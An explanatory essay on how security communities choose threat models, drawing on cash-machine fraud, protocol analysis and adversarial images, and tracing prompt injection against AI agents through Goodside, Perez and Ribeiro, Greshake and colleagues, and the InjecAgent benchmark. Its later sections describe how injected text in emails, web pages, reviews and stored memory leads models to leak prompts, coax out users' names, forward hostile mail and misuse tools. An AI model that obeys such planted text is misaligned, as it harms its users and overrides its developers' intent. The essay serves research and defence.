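# How AI Security Communities Choose Threat Models, and What They Miss

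## What is a threat model, and what is an AI agent?

A threat model describes what someone wants to protect, who might attack it, and what the attacker knows and can do. Calling a system secure only makes sense relative to a threat model, written or assumed, because a lock that stops a passer-by may not stop a locksmith. An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. Research on agent security has concentrated on prompt injection, in which text given to the model overrides what its developer or user intended.

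### The parts of an agent

Suppose a user tells an email assistant to sort the morning's mail and answer anything about Thursday's meeting. An ordinary program on a host computer, which may be the user's laptop or a rented server, collects the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any notes from earlier sessions (the assistant's stored memory), and passes them to the language model. The text that the model processes at one time is its context window. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. Some of the text it produces is a request to use a tool, for example to list the new messages, open one of them or send a reply. The program carries out the request by contacting an outside service, here the email provider, and adds the result to the context window. The model then processes the enlarged text and produces its next request, and the loop repeats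 until the job is done.

Most of this system is ordinary software. The login page, the program that runs the loop, the file that holds the memory and the provider's servers would look much the same if a person chose each step. The new part is that a language model chooses the steps, and nobody can fully predict its choices. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by a team from Google, Nvidia, three universities and two smaller groups, uses the term "action boundary" for the places where those choices take effect, including file access, command execution, network communication and changes to stored memory.

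An asset is anything that deserves protection. ASPR, a US health agency, borrows a very broad definition for its glossary, in which an asset is anything that has value to an organization. The assistant's assets are the mailbox, the saved passwords and, less obviously, the ability to send mail in the user's name. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an attacker as "a party who acts with malicious intent to compromise an information system", so a user who deletes a year of mail by accident is not an attacker. A capability is something the attacker can do, such as sending the user a message, reading traffic on the office network or running a program on the host computer. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards institute, covers weak procedures and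 internal controls as well as faulty code.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that the system's owner trusts to different degrees. A stranger's message crosses one when it enters the context window. The attack surface is all the places where an attacker can interact with the system. NIST's *attack surface* entry includes points where an attacker can try to extract data as well as points of entry. The assistant's attack surface includes the inbox and, less obviously, the login page, the memory file and the code that opens attachments.

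### Two things called a threat model

Adam Shostack, a consultant who led the design of Microsoft's threat modeling tool, distinguishes two main senses of "threat model" in *Who Are “We”?*. In the older sense, a threat model is a set of stated assumptions, and "a network attacker" can be a complete answer to "what's your threat model?" In the later sense, it is the product of examining a particular system, and usually includes diagrams, lists of threats and countermeasures, and tables that link them. It is easier to use "threat model" for the assumptions and "threat modeling" for the examination.

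Research papers mostly use the older sense. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for designers of Internet protocols, defines a threat model as the capabilities an attacker is "assumed to be able to deploy against a resource". It describes the usual Internet threat model, in which the attacker controls nearly the whole channel between two computers and can read, delete, alter or forge any message on it without detection, but has not compromised either computer. A protocol designed for this threat model must work over a hostile network but need not work on a laptop that someone has already broken into.

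*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contains a comparable statement for agents. The attacker's goal is to make the agent misuse its resources, for instance by sending a private file elsewhere. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model's internals. The attacker's access consists of control or influence over material the agent will encounter, such as web pages, documents, code repositories or tool output. The paper also lists the trusted components: the host's operating system, the isolation around the agent, and the component that permits or refuses each action. The model is not on that list, and the paper makes no assumption about how well the model resists manipulation.

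Researchers choose assumptions like these rather than discovering them by examining a product. A reader can fairly ask whether real attackers resemble the assumed one, but an experiment that starts from that assumption cannot show whether they do.

Threat modeling, by contrast, should reveal things that the people doing it did not know. *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) organizes the work around four questions, whose wording Shostack refined between 2006 and 2014. The first is "What are we working on?" Teams often answer by drawing how data moves through the system. A course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison has people identify users, active components, stored data and trust boundaries. Shostack resists changing "working on" to "building" because that would include everything the team finished long ago and could now change only with great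 difficulty.

Shostack deliberately kept the second question, "What can go wrong?", plain so that people can answer it without knowing STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, or any other specialist method. The third question is "What are we going to do about it?" A team may reduce, remove or accept a risk, or transfer it to someone else. He also counts a decision not to do something, along with the reason, as a useful result. His example is a team that drops a plan to collect pictures of identity cards at signup because it would have to guard data that it never used again.

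The last question is "Did we do a good job?" At first this was a fairly mechanical check that a diagram and some threats existed, and it later included checking whether anyone had fixed the problems. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which Shostack wrote with fourteen other practitioners, uses "good enough" instead of "good". He grants that this wording suits organizations that are just starting, but thinks it takes attention away from the long run.

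### Why a model can take data for instructions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and works by predicting the next token from all the tokens so far. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email reach it as one sequence. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside the model there is no "data" and no "instructions", only a next token. Developers do label parts of the sequence, for example as the user's words or a tool's output. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models internally represent who is speaking and found that the way a text sounds can outweigh its label.

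Engineers found ways to separate data from commands in older systems. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier gives the example of the telephone network, which once carried voices and control commands together, so a caller could whistle commands at the switch. A new standard in the 1980s moved the commands to their own channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterized queries prevent this by treating the typed text as data, whatever it contains. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent, because the available remedies try to impose a distinction between data and commands on a technology that does not have one.

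Users also do not always want the separation. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that these models are useful because they follow instructions in content. If the user tells the email assistant to do whatever Maria asks in her latest message, then the text of that email is a legitimate instruction, and a rule against ever obeying emails would break the product. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly argues that agents often need to take up new instructions during a task but lack a deterministic mechanism for deciding when that is safe.

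Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types to the model, as when a visitor to a company's customer-service bot enters text meant to override the developer's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker has no access to the system and leaves text where the agent will read it. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it. To attack the email assistant this way, a stranger needs only the user's address, and the user is the victim. The stakes vary widely. Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025) quotes a statement by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, which mentions attackers who want to bias an agent's opinion while it shops and others who want it to leak private data.

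Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its maker prohibits, and the usual example is a recipe for napalm. The user is the attacker rather than the victim. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", insists on separating it from jailbreaking because developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection. They see a model that embarrasses its vendor as someone else's problem.

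Usage is not settled, though. According to the vendor Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, jailbreaking is classified as a form of prompt injection in two widely used references, the OWASP list of risks to language-model applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalog of attacks on AI. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only when the text impersonates a more privileged source, such as the developer's own instructions. Two counts of "prompt injection" may therefore include different kinds of attacks.

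### What a threat model leaves out

Suppose a researcher tests the email assistant against an attacker who can only write emails. A message that leads the assistant to forward private mail is in scope. A flaw in the login system is out of scope, even if it would let a stranger read the whole mailbox without fooling the assistant. This exclusion doesn't make the study wrong, but even if the assistant resisted every attack, the results would not show whether the login system is secure.

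A study's scope can also be narrower than the attacker's access suggests. An attacker who can send email could attach a file that crashes the program that opens it, but a study limited to text that steers the model would exclude that attack.

A threat model has to exclude some threats. Rescorla and Korver say it should identify the threats of concern and rule others "explicitly out of scope", because nearly every system will fall to an attacker with enough dedication and resources. If the assumed attacker can do anything, there is nothing left to test. They exclude compromised end-systems because protecting against an attack from one is "extraordinarily difficult", though they say a good design can limit the damage.

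Leaving something out of a threat model creates a blind spot only if nobody else examines it. Shostack notes that a mobile app and the servers behind it often belong to separate teams, and that each team is best placed to deal with threats to its own part. Similarly, a researcher who studies hostile emails can leave the login page to specialists, provided they do examine this kind of product. But if every study of email assistants assumes an attacker who only writes emails, the whole field can overlook the login page even if each study is sound on its own terms.

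An exclusion is much easier to revisit if it is written down. Rescorla and Korver's guidelines stated what they excluded, so Arkko and Farrell had a specific exclusion to reconsider eighteen years later. Their 2021 *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model* proposed additions to the guidelines because protection is often also necessary against endpoints that are compromised, malicious or at odds with their users' interests.

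Shostack describes how Julia Slupska and Leonie Tanczer analyzed a smart lock for the risks it poses to a person with an abusive partner. Product teams' usual techniques assume that everyone can trust the administrator. In an abusive home, the abuser may be the administrator or may have demanded the password, and the lock may notify him when his partner tries to shut him out. The assumption of a trustworthy administrator excluded this case without any designer having to decide that it was out of scope. In Shostack's judgment, methods such as STRIDE would not help the partner discover the problem either.

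## How did earlier security communities choose their threat models, and what did they miss?

Security specialists have repeatedly agreed on what kind of attacker to assume, built a great deal on that assumption, and later learned what it left out. This happened with the cryptography in cash machines, the analysis of network protocols, and research on images that fool neural networks.

### Cash machines

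In 1992 a group of British bank customers went to the High Court in London over cash withdrawals they said they had never made. Ross Anderson, then a research student at Cambridge, advised them as an expert and later recalled that 2,000 people were suing 13 banks for £2 million in refunds (*Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, 2015). The banks denied that their systems could be at fault and told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have used the card. Anderson interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements and searched the literature. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) compares the attacks designers had prepared for with the frauds that had taken place.

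Most cash machines used some variant of an IBM design that encrypted the account number with a secret key and took four digits of the result as the PIN. The cipher, the Data Encryption Standard, was published, but anyone who learned the key could work out the PIN for any customer's card, so designers concentrated on keeping the key secret. Two officials each carried one part of a key to the cash machine and typed it in. A "security module", in effect a PC in a safe, managed the keys so that the bank's own programmers saw them only in encrypted form. Designers aimed to make systematic fraud impossible unless at least two employees conspired.

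The makers of cash machines got this threat model from the cryptographers they hired from government, who brought the military assumptions that the opponent had the skills of a signals intelligence agency and that secrecy was the main defense. The model also suited manufacturers and evaluators, because a manufacturer can sell a box that protects keys and an evaluator can certify that the box has no known technical loopholes. Networks of banks also benefited, since security modules let customers use another bank's machines without exposing their PINs to that bank's programmers.

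The cash-machine frauds rarely involved breaking the cipher. A bank clerk in Hastings issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. He could hide them because any item that appeared on a cash-machine statement was left off the full statement sent by post. When the customer finally complained, the bank did not believe her, and the thefts came to light only because the clerk confessed. In Scotland, a maintenance engineer fitted a cash machine with a handheld computer that recorded account numbers and PINs. Two men convicted in Winchester had stood in queues, watched people type their PINs and picked up their discarded receipts, which showed the full account number.

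One small institution gave every customer the same PIN because of a programming error. One make of cash machine paid out ten banknotes when anyone typed a certain test sequence, and a bank printed the sequence in its branch manual. Theft from the mail accounted for an estimated 30% of British payment-card losses. When Anderson asked for a higher card limit, his bank posted two cards and their PINs to a building where intruders had torn open the mail a few days earlier. Another bank had kept theft down by requiring two people to handle unissued cards. Its head office abolished the rule to cut costs, and losses rose tenfold. The managers who noticed kept quiet to protect their careers.

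Anderson also collected examples of the weaknesses that worried the equipment industry, such as homemade ciphers, keys that were too short and hidden back doors in security modules. Only two of the cases he listed had led to losses, and he thought both could equally count as implementation failures. He concluded that "the threat model was completely wrong."

Security equipment probably does not explain why sophisticated attacks were rare, because many banks had not bought it. At least 1,000 American banks processed their own card transactions, but only 300 of these processing centers had bought a security module by late 1990. Anderson's sample is a better reason for caution. He was working for the plaintiffs, held some material back for legal reasons, and reported cases rather than a count of all frauds. His cases establish that ordinary fraud was common and that designers had neglected it,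 but not what share of all fraud it made up. He did not dismiss codebreaking either. He cited an estimate that about £30,000 of specialist computer time would recover one of the keys that banks shared with each other, and he thought the Mafia might one day build a machine to do it.

He blamed the mistake on a consensus that conferences and the literature reinforced through the 1980s. Designers concentrated on what could happen instead of what was likely. They also expected each bank to have or hire the expertise to build a secure system from the components, but many organizations had no computer security team. For example, security modules could issue a warning when a programmer was experimenting with them, but few banks had written the software to pass the warning on.

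The consensus lasted because hardly anyone outside the banks could see the failures. Anderson contrasts this with aviation, where investigators from several organizations examine each crash and instructors pass on the findings. Bank security had no such system, and the banks' denials made it even harder to learn from failures. English banks argued that a computer fault would scatter disputed withdrawals around the country, so withdrawals near the customer's home pointed to a careless customer. But theft by branch staff produces the same pattern. In June 1992 the responsible minister put errors at no more than two in three million transactions. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the figure rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000. Customers bore the consequences of errors the banks didn't acknowledge. In 1985 a teenage girl, on her lawyers' advice,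 pleaded guilty to stealing £40 from her father, when the bank had actually made a clerical error.

### Network protocols

Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao also assumed a powerful attacker, but they did so because they wanted to prove things. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message to a user with that user's public function, but only the user can decrypt it, using a private function. Such systems usually stop an attacker who only listens. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) focuses on an attacker who also takes part in the exchange.

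Suppose Alice encrypts a secret for Bob and sends it with her name attached. Bob decrypts it, encrypts it again for the named sender, and returns it as confirmation. An attacker who intercepts Alice's message can send it on under another name, and Bob will return the secret in a form the attacker can read. Putting Alice's name inside the encrypted part, next to the secret, prevents this. But Dolev and Yao showed that wrapping the secret in another layer of encryption as a precaution makes the protocol breakable again. Because extra encryption can weaken a protocol, informal arguments about security easily go wrong.

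"On the Security of Public Key Protocols" (Dolev and Yao, 1983) describes an attacker who can obtain any message on the network and alter or replay messages. The attacker is also a legitimate user who can start and receive conversations. But the attacker cannot break the encryption or tamper with the directory of public encryption functions, and each user keeps their private decryption function secret.

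These limits made proofs possible. A message in this model is a secret with a stack of encryptions and decryptions applied to it, and an encryption next to its matching decryption cancels out. The attacker can only add operations from a known list. A protocol is secure if no sequence of these operations can cancel the whole stack and leave the bare secret, so the question of its security has a definite answer. For the simplest family of two-person protocols, Dolev and Yao proved that a protocol is secure exactly when the first message carries at least one layer of encryption and no participant can compose a reply that applies their own decryption without also applying their own encryption. For protocols that put names inside the encrypted part, they gave an algorithm that decides the question in a reasonable time. Dolev, Even and Karp then found a faster method for a related class of protocols.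 Course slides from the University of Texas at Austin describe later tools that automatically search every state of a small model for a violation.

People who use the model also don't have to predict what attackers are likely to do, which the bank designers got wrong. If no sequence of permitted moves reveals the secret, it doesn't matter which sequence a real attacker would prefer.

A security proof in the Dolev–Yao model covers only attackers who keep to the moves the model permits. Dolev and Yao noted that other kinds of sabotage could defeat a protocol. Their model treats decryption as a symbolic operation that takes no time. On a real computer, decryption takes time, and how long it takes can depend on the private key. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker who measures those times carefully may be able to work out the key without breaking the cipher mathematically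 or violating any rule of the protocol. The proof is still valid, but the system that runs the protocol may be insecure. The model also assumes that encryption is unbreakable, which in practice depends on the people who install it. Anderson found banks that used the RSA cipher with keys of 100 to 400 bits, when at least 500 were necessary for any real margin of safety.

The other large omission is the computer at each end. Assuming that only the owner knows a private function means assuming that nobody has broken into the owner's machine. The 2003 guidelines by Rescorla and Korver also assumed, for Internet protocols generally, that the attacker controlled the channel and the endpoints had not been compromised. They described weaker attackers too, such as one who can read traffic but not send any, or one who can send forged packets but not read the replies. All of these attackers are on the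 network, so a protocol can meet the standard in full even if the company that receives a message then sells it.

No single discovery exposed this gap, and one of the people who revisited it, Eric Rescorla ("Ekr"), had co-written the 2003 guidelines. *Considerations for modern COMSEC protocol design* (Ekr and Chris, 2020) listed matters that the guidelines had not covered in detail, starting with how to limit the period that a compromise affects. *RFC 3552 additions* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020), an early draft of the additions described in the previous section, questioned a threat model that covers only communications, because it "may not entirely match today's reality". Arkko also presented broader threat models as an aid in defending against pervasive monitoring. This work kept the assumption that the network is hostile and added an attacker at the endpoint.

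### Small perturbations

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could take an image that a neural network classified correctly, change its pixels so slightly that a person would see no difference, and get a different answer from the network. Researchers called such inputs adversarial examples, and many came to define them by the smallness of the change. The usual form of the problem is:

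maximize L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, and δ is the change, or perturbation. L is the loss, which is higher the more wrong the network's answer is. ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change, and ε is the limit on that size. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance between the two images, and with p = 0, it is the number of values changed. A common limit is 8/255, so each value on a scale from 0 to 255 may move by at most 8. An attacker who knows the inside of the network can calculate the gradient, which shows how to adjust each pixel to increase the loss. The network's score is the share of test images it still classifies correctly after the attack.

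Researchers liked limiting attackers to tiny changes to an image because it made defenses easy to test. A tiny change should not turn a cat into a dog, so the altered image keeps the original's label and nobody has to look at it. A computer can therefore test a defense on thousands of images, and two laboratories that use the same images and the same limit, ε, can compare results. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), a critique that Ian Goodfellow co-wrote, reports that he and his earlier co-authors had meant this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems.

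Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defenses, many of them presented as contributions to security. They then searched for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make an indistinguishable change to an image they had not chosen, but could not find a compelling example. People who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers who put advertisements in images build the image from scratch.

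The most common example in papers was a stop sign, subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker who wants a crash has no reason to be subtle, and could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Wind also knocks signs down, so the car's designers must already handle a missing sign. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about face recognition at a guarded door, where an attacker would prefer a disguise that also fools the guard.

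They also proposed a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the network gets the next image wrong. Every defense they surveyed was vulnerable because each made some errors on ordinary images. Many defenses increased that error rate, so they made the simplest attack easier while making a harder one more difficult.

The rule is not a very good measure of how noticeable a change is. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but usually counts as a large change, while two images at the same mathematical distance from an original can look very different. To see what a less restricted attacker could do, Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defense for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Nobody had yet broken this defense under the usual rules. When they altered only the background and left the digit plainly legible,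 the defense failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also defeated it, typically within six tries and with no knowledge of the network.

Goodfellow disagreed with part of this. He argued that the number of errors a network makes on a random test set matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find those errors, repeat them and reuse them against other networks. He would choose a defense by estimating how often attackers will be present. In an example from his earlier work, one defended network was the better choice, despite its lower accuracy on ordinary images, only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. This seems a fair answer to the test set attack, but the case for a defense then depends on facts about attackers that the benchmark does not contain.

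The benchmark could also make defenses look more robust than they were. Finding the worst small change is computationally hard, so researchers approximate it, and a weak approximation overstates a defense's strength. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defenses that later work showed to be less robust than reported. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes one of the best known, defensive distillation, whose inventors claimed it cut attacks' success rate to 0.5%. A stronger attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner succeeded against it 100% of the time.

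### What practitioners worried about

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organizations that ran machine-learning systems. Each organization picked the attack that would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. Six chose theft of the model, and only two chose adversarial examples. None chose physical adversarial examples, such as an altered stop sign, perhaps because few of them had cars or drones. One security analyst said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" and was more concerned about targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware.

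The respondents were describing worries rather than attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning ranked first because Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had manipulated into posting abuse, was so well known. Only 5 of the 28 organizations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Nobody chose attacks on the machine-learning supply chain or on the software that a system depends on, even though these most resemble the traditional attacks that the same people dealt with every day. Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning toolkits were already secure against manipulation because large companies had released them. The interviews are therefore good evidence that practitioners had different priorities from researchers, but not that the practitioners' priorities were right.

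The sample was also small and included no startups. It consisted mainly of security-sensitive organizations, mostly in the United States or Europe. The numbers are a little inconsistent. The votes add up to 29, and Siva Kumar and colleagues give the share of organizations without adequate tools as 25 of 28 in one place and 22 of 25 in another.

Evidence about attackers themselves is harder to get. At a research seminar in Germany in July 2022, participants from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked into this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined data from a security company's working detector of phishing websites, which had given uncertain results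 for roughly 9,000 pages in one month. The vast majority of these pages looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small group of the others, the team found tricks that had been known for decades and still worked.

This is suggestive, but the method would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely, because such a page would not have been among the uncertain ones. A successful gradient attack might produce such a page. The team asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

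Their argument about the money and effort an attack takes doesn't depend on that answer. A real attacker will take the route that requires the least money and effort overall, which may avoid the model altogether. Even an attacker who targets the model may face other defenses. At Facebook, a spammer had to get past several layers, each of which combined machine learning with other techniques. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack by the number of queries it sends to the model. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winner submitted last. Both teams also relied on their knowledge of phishing, which a query count doesn't measure. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences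 from 2019 to 2021. Three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues still considered the findings of all 88 papers significant, and they wanted researchers to work more closely with industry.

Some cases presented as real attacks are unconvincing. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews purported real-world examples, mostly from the MITRE ATLAS catalog. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics had attacked a system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to.

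### The case for the toy problem

The best defense of the small-perturbation rule is that it was never supposed to describe an attacker. Anyone who can change an image freely can also change it slightly, so a network that fails under slight changes will also fail against an attacker with more freedom. Robustness to small perturbations is therefore necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. Goodfellow also noted in 2018 that work on small perturbations could be useful basic research if it revealed something fundamental about neural networks, with consequences for security coming later.

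*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls small-perturbation robustness a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. The paper still defends the problem because everyone could at least tell that it was unsolved. For language models, researchers have no agreed limit on what an attacker may type, and often no agreed definition of success, so progress is harder to measure. Rando and colleagues argue that if the field cannot make progress on carefully scoped problems, there is little hope for the vaguer ones.

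They also give the opposing view, that the field has moved past toy problems and is finally attempting real security problems. They propose that papers state whether they aim to study real vulnerabilities or to advance scientific understanding, and that readers judge them accordingly. A demonstration that someone can cause serious harm is valuable even if nobody can define the harm precisely, but work that aims at understanding should have a well-defined problem.

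By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought that progress on the toy problem had not transferred to anything else. The best defenses worked by training directly against the benchmark's own attack, and they did not carry over to other threat models. A full solution might still transfer where partial ones did not. That possibility is hard to refute because nobody has a full solution, but it is little reason to call a partial solution a security improvement.

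Researchers still use different threat models. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, from November 2026, defines an attack as a change within a fixed distance ε. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on systems that detect intruders in computer networks, treats gradient attacks as a powerful research tool with little practical relevance to those systems. Outsiders cannot see the detector's internals, easily query it, or alter one feature of network traffic without disturbing others. Researchers still use the small-perturbation rule to study neural networks, but few papers on deployed systems still defend it as an account of what attackers do.

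### What the cases share and where they differ

In each case, the threat model gave people something they needed for their work: a product to certify, a theorem to prove or a score to improve. They could succeed at this whether or not real attackers resembled the assumed one. A certifier who tests a security module will not learn about the clerk in Hastings, and a higher score on MNIST does not show how spammers behave. Correction had to come from people who studied criminals and their victims, the time computations took, or the logs of a working phishing detector.

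Threat models that assumed a strong attacker still missed other kinds of attack. Dolev and Yao gave their attacker control of the entire network. The bank designers assumed a government codebreaker, but that threat model did not address PINs left in a college pigeonhole. The standard attacker in image research was too strong in one way and too weak in another, since it often knew everything about the neural network but could change the picture only slightly.

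The cases differ most in how much of the earlier work survived once attacks were found. Dolev and Yao stated their assumptions and proved their results from them, so Kocher's discovery limited what the proofs meant for real systems but didn't make any of them false. Engineers could keep the protocols and deal with timing separately. The bank designers' assumptions were built into products and into the banks' legal position, and customers kept losing money while the banks insisted that nothing was wrong. Many of the perturbation defenses failed even against the attacker they were designed for, but few people outside research depended on them.

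The evidence against the three threat models also varies in strength. Anderson had thefts and court records, and anyone can repeat Kocher's measurements. The critics of small perturbations have good arguments about what attackers would prefer, but their main empirical finding is that nobody has found such attacks in the wild. Attackers may have ignored gradients only because easier methods still worked, and that could change if defenders ever blocked those methods.

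## How did prompt injection become the main threat studied in AI agents?

Attackers can carry out prompt injection by typing ordinary text, without the mathematics that researchers had used to fool image classifiers. On 3 May 2022 the AI safety startup Preamble privately warned OpenAI that such text could make GPT-3, its language model at the time, depart from its task. OpenAI confirmed receipt within thirty minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). The problem became widely known that September. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits Jon Cefalu with the private report and Riley Goodside with making the flaw public on Twitter.

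### The user as attacker

On 11 September 2022 Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate an English sentence into French. The sentence contained an order to print something else, and GPT-3 printed it, then did so again when the request warned that the text might contain a trick. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the attack the next day and compared it to SQL injection, because developers were building products by joining their own instructions and a customer's text into a single string. Willison hoped that OpenAI would let developers submit instructions and data separately, but a reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already accepted them separately and was still vulnerable.

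Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By the following April he thought a separate channel for data would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on existing language models.

Members of the public had already attacked a Twitter bot run by Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs. The bot used GPT-3 to answer tweets about remote work, and users made it reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, hundreds of people tried the attack before the bot shut down.

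Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, measured how often such attacks worked. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications and attacked them as a malicious user might, with two possible aims. In "goal hijacking" the user makes the application print a chosen phrase, and in "prompt leaking" the user makes it reveal the developer's instructions. Their best hijacking attack worked 58.6% of the time with an offensive phrase and 70% with a harmless one, and their best leaking attack worked 23.6% of the time. The most capable GPT-3 model they tested was the easiest to hijack, while hijacking worked in only 13.8% of attempts on the least capable. Perez and Ribeiro concluded that an attacker needed hardly any skill.

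In all these cases, the attacker was the user. Someone who hijacks a grammar checker this way sees a rude phrase on their own screen, and the company running it may be embarrassed or have some secrets exposed.

### Moving the attacker into the content

By February 2023, companies were connecting language models to search engines, documents and email, so a model might read text that neither its developer nor its user had written. That month, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described how an attacker could plant instructions in such text without ever interacting with the application directly, and called this attack indirect prompt injection.

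The researchers first tested the attack on a mock chat application that could search, open web pages, read and send email, look up contacts and save notes. Its tools returned only material the team had prepared, and the application could not contact any real system. The researchers then tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's new search assistant, through a browser feature that let it read whatever page the user had open. They kept their test pages on their own machines so strangers would not come across them.

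In one test, a web page led Bing Chat to coax a user playing a journalist into giving a name, then urge them to click a link that could have sent the name to the attacker. The mock email assistant forwarded a hostile message to people in the user's address book, where it could take over their assistants too. In another test, the mock application saved part of an attack in its notes and came under the attacker's control again in a later session. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, was harder to attack, and the attacks that were possible became much less effective inside larger projects. The team reported examples rather than success rates, so the paper is good evidence that these attacks were possible, but not of how often they would work.

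The change of attacker mattered mainly because the attacker and the victim were now different people. A malicious user of an email assistant can misuse only a mailbox he already controls, while a stranger who writes to the assistant may be able to misuse someone else's. The stranger does not have to be present during the attack, and a single web page can affect everyone whose assistant reads it. Greshake and colleagues compared reading untrusted content to running a stranger's code, which security engineers already considered a serious danger.

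Indirect prompt injection also made some existing protections irrelevant. Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed in certain jailbreaks, but it followed similar instructions when they came from a web page. Companies also can't stop these attacks by suspending abusive customers, because the attacker could be anyone who writes on the web.

Greshake and colleagues thought that machine-learning security researchers might have overlooked attacks like indirect prompt injection, which took little skill and almost no knowledge of the model. At about the same time, Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers take whatever route requires the least money and effort. Indirect prompt injection gave researchers a plausible attacker who was easy to imitate.

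The 2023 paper covered many kinds of harm. An attacker might bias a summary, hide a source from the user, slow the system down or persuade the user to do something foolish. The benchmarks that followed kept the same attacker but concentrated on a narrower harm, in which the agent uses a tool the way the attacker wants.

### InjecAgent

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, March 2024) describes itself as the first benchmark for indirect prompt injection against agents with tools. In one of its cases, a user asks a health app for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The attacker controls the text of that review but not the reviewer's name or the rating. The attack succeeds if the agent's next action is to book the appointment.

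The benchmark combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, which gives 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions would cause direct harm, for example by moving money or unlocking a front door. The other 32 would steal data, and they count as successful only if the agent both fetches the private information and emails it to the attacker. GPT-4 drafted the cases and people corrected them. About 30% of the drafted attacker instructions lacked a detail that the tool needed. The team added these details because an agent that stopped to ask for them would have looked secure.

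InjecAgent does not run any real tools. Each test case assumes that the agent has already chosen the right tool for the user's request, and supplies a prepared response from that tool. When an agent then tries to fetch private data, GPT-4 makes the data up. The main success rate also does not measure whether the user got a useful answer, although Zhan and colleagues rated the responses separately for relevance and clarity. They excluded unusable output from the main rate because an agent that produces nonsense has neither resisted the attack nor fallen for it.

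An agent built on GPT-4 with a standard prompt for using tools followed the attacker's instructions 24% of the time. Adding a fixed sentence that urged the model to comply raised the rate to 47%. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to use tools followed them far less often, 6.6% of the time without the sentence and 7.1% with it. With Claude 2, the sentence lowered the rate from 11.4% to 3.4%, perhaps because it made the attack easier for the model to recognize.

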